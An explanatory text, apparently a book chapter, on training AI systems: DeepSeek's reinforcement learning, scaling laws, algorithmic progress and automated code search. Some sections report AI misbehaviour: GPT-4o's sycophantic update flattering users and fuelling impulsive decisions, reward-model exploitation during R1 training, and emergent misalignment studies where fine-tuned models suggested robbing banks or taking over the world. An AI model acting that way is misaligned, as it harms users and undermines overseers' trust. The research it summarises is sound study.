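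DeepSeek tested the limits of this approach with a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped the usual stage of fine-tuning on human examples of reasoning, because it thought human habits might limit what the model discovered. DeepSeek instructed the model only to reason first and then answer, in a fixed format. Simple rules determined the rewards. A program checked the final answer to a maths problem against the known answer, or ran the model's code on test cases, and another rule checked the format.

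For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm gave each answer an advantage, *A* = (*r* − mean)/(standard deviation), where *r* is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. If four answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other twelve get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, no answer scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

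No gradient can pass through the program that marks the answers, so the algorithm computes how each weight affects the probability of the tokens the model wrote. It then changes the weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely. This combines selection with gradient descent, since the marking program's scores identify the better attempts and backpropagation computes how to change billions of weights to produce more like them. The algorithm also limits how much a single update can change the model, and penalises large departures from a recent copy of it.

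Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and the model wrote about 5.3 million answers in total. DeepSeek tested it on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils. Its average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (some accounts, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give the earlier reported figure of 71.0%). Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. The run took about 198 hours on 512 chips, which would cost $202,000 to rent at $2 per chip-hour, excluding the cost of making the base model.

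Training also changed how the model worked. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. Nobody had programmed the model to recheck its work, and nobody knew which weights were responsible.

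Some of this ability was there before any reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already sometimes stopped to reconsider. The training probably made useful habits more frequent and reliable and also developed new ones, but it is hard to tell how much it did of each. Liu and colleagues also read DeepSeek's algorithm, which is short enough for people to understand, and found that it was biased. They removed two terms from the formulas, one of them the division by the standard deviation. With the simplified recipe, a much smaller model with 7 billion weights scored 43.3% on the same competition.

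The method has since spread widely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning systems of 2024 to 2026, including OpenAI's o1, Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek's models. The book covers checkable rewards for science and computer networks as well as mathematics and code.

A good checker can take a lot of work to build, though. While preparing the later model DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of competition programming problems whose official test cases weren't public. It had a language model write programs to generate tests, then discarded the tests that known correct solutions failed and kept those that caught known incorrect ones. Nobody can build a checker this neatly for something like a poem.

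R1-Zero also got no better at things its rewards didn't measure. Its answers were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, that reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered performance at coding.

No simple rule can check whether a response is helpful, so DeepSeek trained a second network to predict which responses a judge would prefer. This kind of reward is easier to exploit than a rule-based one. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training.

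### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI made a similar mistake with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the causes. But the explanation fits Hanson's point that in entangled systems, changes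 that work separately may not work together.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It later said this was the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in part by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

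By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this without understanding the weights because it had saved a copy of that version. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process, much as dairy breeders began measuring fertility after it had declined.

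### Emergent misalignment

Sycophancy was close to what the new reward measured, but retraining can also change behavior that seems unrelated to the training task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes spoke of harming people or taking over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

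The best-known figure, that about 20% of answers were misaligned, comes from eight questions that Betley's team chose because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. That is still striking for a model trained only on code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the data presented it as educational. So the effect depends on the apparent reason for writing the code as well as on its flaws.

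Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and got the same effect from bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice. Bad examples caused mild misalignment once they made up a quarter of the health data or three quarters of the code data.

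Reinforcement learning can also cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers in narrow subjects, and it became more broadly misaligned as training went on. Each reward is a single number, so it can't convey much about how to be malicious. They concluded that the model probably already had some representation of bad characters, which the training made more active.

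Other models are less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models twice each on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned both times. Three others did once. In one test, models completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version of one large model wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code version wrote about going after the person with a gun.

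Stopping training earlier often avoids the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, an earlier copy had at least 90% of the skill and no significant misalignment. They couldn't save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they used a much lower learning rate, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of the skill. But all 12 open models became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice, and none reached 90% of the skill first. The skill and the misalignment were unsurprisingly harder to separate in this case, because reckless medical advice is itself harmful.

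Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had less success avoiding it by changing the training schedule. None of the several schedules they tried clearly gave better general behaviour with an equal or lower training error. The two results may be compatible, because a model can learn nearly all of a skill while its training error is still falling.

It also seems easy to reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and after 35 steps, with a little over a hundred examples, the misalignment had practically gone. Correct health advice worked almost as well. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that an apparently instant recovery in its own experiments was largely due to a difference in response length in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned and aligned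 again repeatedly. Quick recoveries in other experiments need to be checked for the same difference in length.

There is still no agreed explanation. Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o for patterns of activity that had become stronger, and found one associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better, which is good evidence that the pattern contributes to misalignment. But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model adopts an evil character. They found that questions drew more malicious answers the closer they were to the training data in the original model's internal representation, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the rate of misalignment by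 about half on average. They also tried to correct a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a pattern found in one trained on insecure code, but this made it worse.

Other researchers point to the intent that the data seem to imply, or to properties of training itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that the experiments have differed too much to test these explanations against one another. Meanwhile, engineers can stop training early, check the data or go back to a saved copy of the model, but only if they think to measure the behaviour that changed.

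Retraining an em by gradient descent would carry the same danger. People teach computer security for years without becoming criminals, and an em that studied the subject in the ordinary way presumably wouldn't either. But adjusting its synapses directly to raise its score on one task might also change its character. The owner could keep the old copy, but would still need a way to notice that the new one was a worse person.

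## Building larger systems by scaling laws

Gradient descent can set the weights of a network of almost any size, but training a very large one is so expensive that engineers can usually afford to do it only once. They have to decide beforehand how big to make it and how much data to train it on. To choose, they train many small networks, fit a curve to their errors, and use the curve to predict the error of larger ones.

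### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula to their errors:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the model's average error per token. To score one token, take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and take minus its natural logarithm. A probability of 100% scores 0, and 10% scores about 2.3.
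- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the error that even an ideal model would make, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next.
- A/N^α is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra error that comes from limited training data.
- A, B, α and β, like E, are constants that the researchers get by fitting the curve. The exponents α and β determine how fast the two extra errors shrink.

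The last two terms add up to the reducible error, which is the part that a bigger model and more text can remove.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text, so with a fixed amount of computation, more weights means less text. A scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 recommended using most of any extra computation to add weights, and companies built very large models accordingly. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that weights and text should grow at the same rate. They predicted that the computation used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, would have been better used on a model a quarter of the size with about four times as much text. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, and it beat Gopher on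 a wide range of tests. They did not need to know how either model answered questions to make this improvement.

The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original graphs and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made things worse. The original constants implied that a model should have about 70 tokens of text per weight, although Chinchilla itself had 20. The corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in the 2022 paper:

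L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla this gives a loss of 1.974, of which 0.157 is reducible. Doubling both the weights and the text takes four times the computation and lowers the reducible loss to 0.122, a cut of 22% (19% with the original constants). The weights and the text both have to grow, because even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would keep nearly half of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

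Spending four times as much money lowers the total loss by less than 2%, to 1.940. The typical probability that the model gives to the right next token rises from 13.9% to 14.4%, which seems like a small gain for the extra money.

The formula itself can also be improved. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that extrapolated more accurately than the Chinchilla form in most of the paper's comparisons. In one comparison, its error far outside the fitted range was about a sixth of the Chinchilla form's.

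### Average error and particular abilities

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over all kinds of text, but people usually want to know whether the model will be able to do a particular task, such as writing a working program. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 tests. Scores on only 18 of them improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Scores on the rest got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend. The pattern could also differ between experiments on the same test. Scores on one commonsense quiz followed a clean curve in one set of experiments but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices.

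Some sudden jumps in a model's test results come from how the test is scored. Suppose a problem in arithmetic has ten steps and the model has to get them all right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves 11% of the problems, and at 95% it solves 60%. Its accuracy on each step improved gradually, but anyone who looked only at the final answers would think the model had suddenly learned arithmetic.

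This can't be the whole explanation. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) measured the probability that models gave to the correct token, which should rise gradually if the ability does, and still found abrupt jumps. Chance partly determined when an ability appeared. The average loss still fell smoothly, perhaps because a model learns a very large number of separate things at different times, so the individual jumps average out.

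Engineers can still use the loss to choose between designs. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their architectures differ. A design that reaches every loss with less compute should therefore reach every ability with less compute, including abilities nobody has predicted. But this comparison only works when the designs are trained on the same data, and developers often change their data.

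### How much came from computation

Models have improved both because developers used more computation and because they used it more efficiently. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate these two effects using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They took the Chinchilla formula and multiplied N and D by factors that grow every year, so that a newer model counts as if it had more weights and text than it does. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to 14 months.

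At that rate, better methods would have had the same effect between 2014 and 2023 as using about 22,000 times as much computation. The computation actually used grew about a million-fold over the same years, and Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to scaling. They warned that they hadn't directly observed methods reduce the computation needed by anywhere near 22,000-fold, and that some methods might help large models much more than small ones.

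In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its parts with older versions, and measured how much more computation it then needed. The changes they tested included the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all of them together made the model 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the improvements overlapped a good deal. Even with generous allowances for things they couldn't test, such as better data, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

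Experiments at different scales accounted for most of the missing progress. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap widened because the transformer's error falls faster as computation grows.

Suppose the reducible error is proportional to C^−a for the new method and C^−b for the old one, where C is computation and a is larger than b. To match the old method's error at C, the new method needs computation proportional to C^(b/a), so the factor by which it reduces computation grows in proportion to C^(1−b/a). If b/a were 0.75, a number chosen only for illustration, this factor would grow tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in C. When two methods have the same exponent, the factor is the same at every scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for nearly all the smaller changes they tested.

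Their curves, extended to the budgets of 2023, imply a total gain of 3,360 times. This is the product of three factors: 352 from the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7 from Chinchilla's better balance of weights and text, and about 2.6 from everything else. The first two make up 88% of the progress, counted in doublings. On this account, many of the gains credited to a stream of new inventions came from using one big invention with more and more computation.

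This also makes the measured speed of progress depend on the baseline. If a company trains the same sort of transformer every year with a bigger budget and never invents anything, its efficiency grows by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM but doesn't grow at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

Ho thinks that scale matters but isn't convinced by such a large extrapolation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he points out that the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments, and calls this heroic. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as transformers, and that the result is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent.

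Better data may explain more of the progress than either paper suggests. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. Switching from the oldest text to the newest improved the models as much as using 12.0 times the computation, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to only 3.7 times. Making both changes was equivalent to about 15 times, well short of the 44 expected if the two gains multiplied. Patel and Han don't dismiss work on models, because much of it made very large training runs possible. Careful selection of text may also help small models more than large ones, since small models have less capacity to spare for poor text.

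Several other estimates cover different things:

- In Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), the evidence is a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The size and the text stay the same, so only the methods can improve.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability extra computation buys, and attributes the rest of the improvement to efficiency.
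- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of ability, including levels that other models passed long before.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach | Small model, fixed text | 1.6× |
| Patel and Han | Small models, better recipes and text | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Methods, extrapolated to large models | 2.1× |
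| Ho and colleagues | Methods and text, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | General ability | 4–8× |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with a level already reached | up to 60× |

The low figures come from small models under controlled conditions, and the high ones come from comparing finished products. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers.

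Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and found that computation accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. The computation used for the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold in that time, while methods shared by all developers improved efficiency 7.5-fold. Methods mattered much more among weaker models, and the computation that major developers needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold. The data end as developers were moving much of their effort into reinforcement learning, so the balance between computation and methods may be different now.

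These results partly support Hanson's view that architecture matters less than a mass of capable detail, since most of the architectural changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped only a little. The transformer is a large exception. But training fills in a neural network's details, so people don't have to find them one at a time. A developer can get more of them by buying more chips and collecting more text.

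### What small experiments can miss

Experiments on small models take little computation, but they may make a method that helps only at large scale look useless. Someone who compared transformers with LSTMs at a tiny scale might have seen a modest gain and not pursued transformers further. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may even harm small models but help large ones. A shortage of computation would then slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

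The opposite mistake is also possible. According to Gundlach, some of the tricks in the training contest, such as a very particular adjustment to the learning rate, probably work only at the size used there.

Companies followed Kaplan's scaling law and trained models that were too big for the amount of text used. Many of the models used to derive the law had fewer than 100 million weights, and later researchers traced the error partly to choices that matter most in small models, such as which weights to count.

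Lourie and colleagues think small experiments deserve a better reputation. People have to choose settings such as the learning rate before training, and small models are much more sensitive to them. In a model with four million weights, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% in one with 134 million. When the researchers tried only four or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. They could see one with 64, and it was accurate with 256. So a new method can look bad in a small test simply because nobody has found the right settings for it.

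Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on an old question about transformers, whether to rescale the numbers flowing through the network before or after each step. The field had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". They reached the same answer with models of 4, 34 and 134 million weights, using about as much compute as five models with a billion weights. But the answer depended on a judgement about irreducible error. If they assumed it was the same for both designs, "before" stayed ahead, but if they let it differ, the curves eventually crossed and "after" did better at sizes they hadn't tested. They preferred "before" because it was easier to tune and did better in the range where they had data.

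Even a careful experimenter therefore needs some large runs to check the results of small ones, and a laboratory with little computing power can't do many. Results from experiments on data are even harder to carry over from small models, because the loss doesn't give a fair comparison when the text changes.

### Cost, text and falling returns

Each further improvement in the loss takes much more computation than the last. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, each halving of the reducible error multiplies the computation needed by about 49. Developers have been able to pay for this so far. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. That is enough to halve the reducible error roughly every two and a half years, even without better methods. If the trend lasts until 2030, training the largest models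 will take about 3,000 times as much computation as it did at the time of the report.

Spending is growing almost as fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Three more years at Anthropic's rate would take it from about $40 billion a year to more than $2.5 trillion. Cheaper chips will help, but spending can't keep growing that fast for very long.

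Text is also in short supply. In Chinchilla's proportions, 3,000 times as much computation calls for about 55 times as much text. Patel and Han point out that most public collections are selections from the same crawl of the web, and that there is a limit to how much people can improve a fixed stock. Companies widely train models on text written by other models, but Patel and Han didn't test how far this can replace text written by people. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages of data will slow progress without stopping it.

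Developers have already found other uses for their computation. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, because it used a smaller model and did more of the later training, such as reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, however, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected a new age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

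Models have kept improving quickly through 2026 despite falling returns on one formula. But if the biggest gains in efficiency come from methods that need scale, slower growth in computation would slow progress both directly and by reducing those gains. Forecasters often treat growth in computation and gains in efficiency as separate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies three yearly growth factors, one of them a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, and gets about tenfold growth a year. That is a reasonable summary of the past, but the threefold gain might not continue if the other two factors stopped growing.

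### Adding hardware to an em

The owner of an em can buy more hardware to run more copies or run them faster, but this doesn't change the mind itself. A company training a language model can use extra hardware to make the model more capable, and can use a formula to predict roughly how much the model's error will fall.

Nobody has a formula like that for neurons. Size alone is a poor guide, since African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, most of them in the cerebellum. Comparing people doesn't help much either, because healthy adult brains rarely differ in size by as much as a factor of two, and their owners also differ in genes and life experience. The models in the Chinchilla experiments differed more than 200-fold in size and were built from the same recipe.

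To fit a scaling law for minds, researchers would have to grow minds of many sizes from scratch, give them different amounts of experience, and test them all. Developers can do this with neural networks because they choose a network's size before training it. A brain scan copies a finished brain of one size. The scan's owner could add neurons, but somebody would have to decide where they go and what they connect to, and the em would then need time to learn to use them. If minds are like language models in this respect, adding neurons without adding experience would give only part of the benefit of adding both.

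An owner could start with smaller changes. Hanson allows that people might enlarge particular brain regions, so the owner could make one region 1% bigger in one copy, 2% in another and 4% in a third, give all three the same year of work, and compare them with an unaltered copy. If performance improved smoothly with size, that would be the beginning of a scaling law, and nobody would need to know what the region does. Relying on the curve for a region twice the size would be risky, though, and testing it there would be much harder than training Chinchilla was, because a failed test would damage a person.

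## Automated search and experimentation

Gradient descent sets a network's weights, and scaling laws help people choose its size. Engineers mostly settle the rest of the training recipe, such as how to arrange the layers, vary the learning rate and write the training code, by trial. They change a few lines of code, train a small model and check whether its error fell. Computers can do much of this work because the changes are text and a program can measure the error.

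### The loop

Automated experimentation repeats five steps:

1. Propose a change to the code or the recipe.
2. Run the changed version.
3. Score the result.
4. Keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise restore the old version.
5. Start again from whatever survived.

This is selection applied to code, with the same four requirements as breeding cattle. Steps 2, 4 and 5 need no insight, since a script can run a program, compare two numbers and restore a file. Step 1 can be random, although good guesses reduce the number of runs needed. Step 3 is harder than it looks because, although a program computes the score, a person has to decide what it should measure, and a badly chosen score doesn't produce an error message. People also decide which parts of the code the loop may change, which limits what it can find.

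### Architecture search

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, at Google, automated the choice of a neural network's architecture. They used one network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks, including details such as the number and size of the filters in each layer. Software built each network, trained it to classify small photographs, and measured its accuracy on photographs held back from training. Reinforcement learning then made the controller more likely to write descriptions like those of the more accurate networks. The search trained 12,800 networks, using 800 graphics chips at once. The best network got 3.65% of the test images wrong, about as good a result as that of the best networks people had designed.

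In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked architectures at random from the same set of possible networks used by DARTS, a leading search method. Random search did slightly better than DARTS on a language task and nearly as well on images. An earlier comparison at Google had found that evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search, so a clever search sometimes helps. But researchers had already put a lot of knowledge into the set of possible networks by allowing only building blocks that were known to work, joined in sensible ways, and most combinations made a decent network.

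### AlphaEvolve

A language model can propose any change to a program, whereas architecture search only picks from options that people have written. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses language models in this way. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The system picks an earlier program from its database and shows it to a Gemini language model, along with its scores and a few other successful programs. The model suggests replacements for particular lines. The system then runs the new program on easy tests, followed by harder ones if it does well, and adds it to the database.

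AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of suggestions from the language model, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. This makes slow tests practical, and the system can use about 100 hours of computing time to test a single program.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. A method from 1969 takes 49, and for 56 years nobody found a better one of the same general kind for ordinary or complex numbers. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. It did so by making 15 successive changes to a program that searches for such methods. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20%.

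AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini. One training routine multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on many details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing tiles, which made the routine 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken about 5% of the training time. To check that the rule generalised, Novikov and colleagues tuned it on half of the matrix shapes and tested it on the other half. Another AlphaEvolve rule assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres and recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It is a few lines long, and the team preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could read it.

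An experiment by Novikov and colleagues bears directly on Hanson's comparison between a brain and object code. They had AlphaEvolve edit code that a compiler had generated for a transformer's attention step. The code was in an intermediate form, easier to read than final machine instructions, but the form's designers meant it for debugging and didn't expect anybody to edit it. The compiler had already optimised the code heavily. AlphaEvolve made the main routine 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster. Software compared the old and new versions on random inputs after each change, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

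Editing generated code is practical when the aim is to make it do the same thing faster, because programmers can check the new version's outputs against the old version's. The same check would work for someone trying to run a brain emulation with less computation.

AlphaEvolve is now an ordinary tool at Google. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that chip designers use the system regularly, and that in two days the system found better rules for managing stored data, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. Google sells AlphaEvolve and lists only successes, so these examples don't show how often it fails.

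### How much the search adds

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, did for these systems what Li and Talwalkar had done for architecture search. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. One asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best. The other works in rounds, and shows the model a random handful of earlier programs that ran without crashing, whether or not they scored well. Each method had $20 to spend on each of nine mathematical problems. The separate programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the rounds did so on six. These are the results for four of the nine, where a higher number is always better:

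| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Separate programs | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packing circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Avoiding small triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, which may explain its big lead on the last problem. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse on two problems when every attempt had to start from the original program. Building on earlier attempts probably helps most when a problem is hard and there is money for a long search.

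The way people set up a problem can matter far more than the search. On the uncertainty inequality, a problem about functions where lower scores are better, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods all reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Expert hints in its instructions also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found its best circle packing in three of three runs with them and one of three without them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

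### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. They started with a coding agent made up of a language model and code that gives the model tools and organises its work. The agent could edit only this code, and the model's weights stayed fixed.

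In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software. Each new agent gets ten tasks at first and 50 more if it can still edit code, while the most promising agents get 200 in all. Every agent that still works goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

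After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the first one. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ones a sensible programmer would suggest, such as viewing and replacing particular lines instead of whole files, and making several attempts and having a model choose among them. Keeping weaker agents helped, because scores dipped twice along the best agent's line of descent. A version of the system that always modified the latest agent made very little progress.

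The new code also helped models it hadn't been developed for. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the original agent solved 23.0% and the evolved agent 33.0%. The agent developed on SWE-bench doubled the original agent's score on Polyglot, but the agent developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

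All of this improvement came from changes outside the opaque part. An em's owner could do the same from the first day without altering the em's brain, by giving the em better tools or by having three copies attempt a job and a fourth choose the best result.

Later systems vary the method of selection or let the agent change more of itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another system, Hyperagents, that can also edit its procedure for making modifications.

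### Autoresearch and the speedruns

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that lets a coding agent run experiments on a single graphics chip. A person writes instructions in a plain text file, telling the agent what to do, what to leave alone and when to stop. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and measures its error on new text. It keeps the edit if the error fell and reverts it otherwise. The error is measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of the new text using the model's predictions. Unlike error per token, this measure stays comparable when the token vocabulary changes.

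An agent can run about 100 five-minute experiments overnight. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* shows a session of 83 experiments in which the agent kept 15 changes, or 18%. One kept change halved the amount of text the model processed before each weight update, so more updates fit into the five minutes. Another session lowered the error by about 2.8%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

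A change like the halved batch might help only because the runs are so short. To test whether such gains carry over to a larger model, Karpathy left an agent working for about two days on a model with 12 layers. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Those changes also helped a model with 24 layers, and together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. This is good evidence that the gains transfer to a model twice as deep, but a model that trains in two hours is still tiny by commercial standards.

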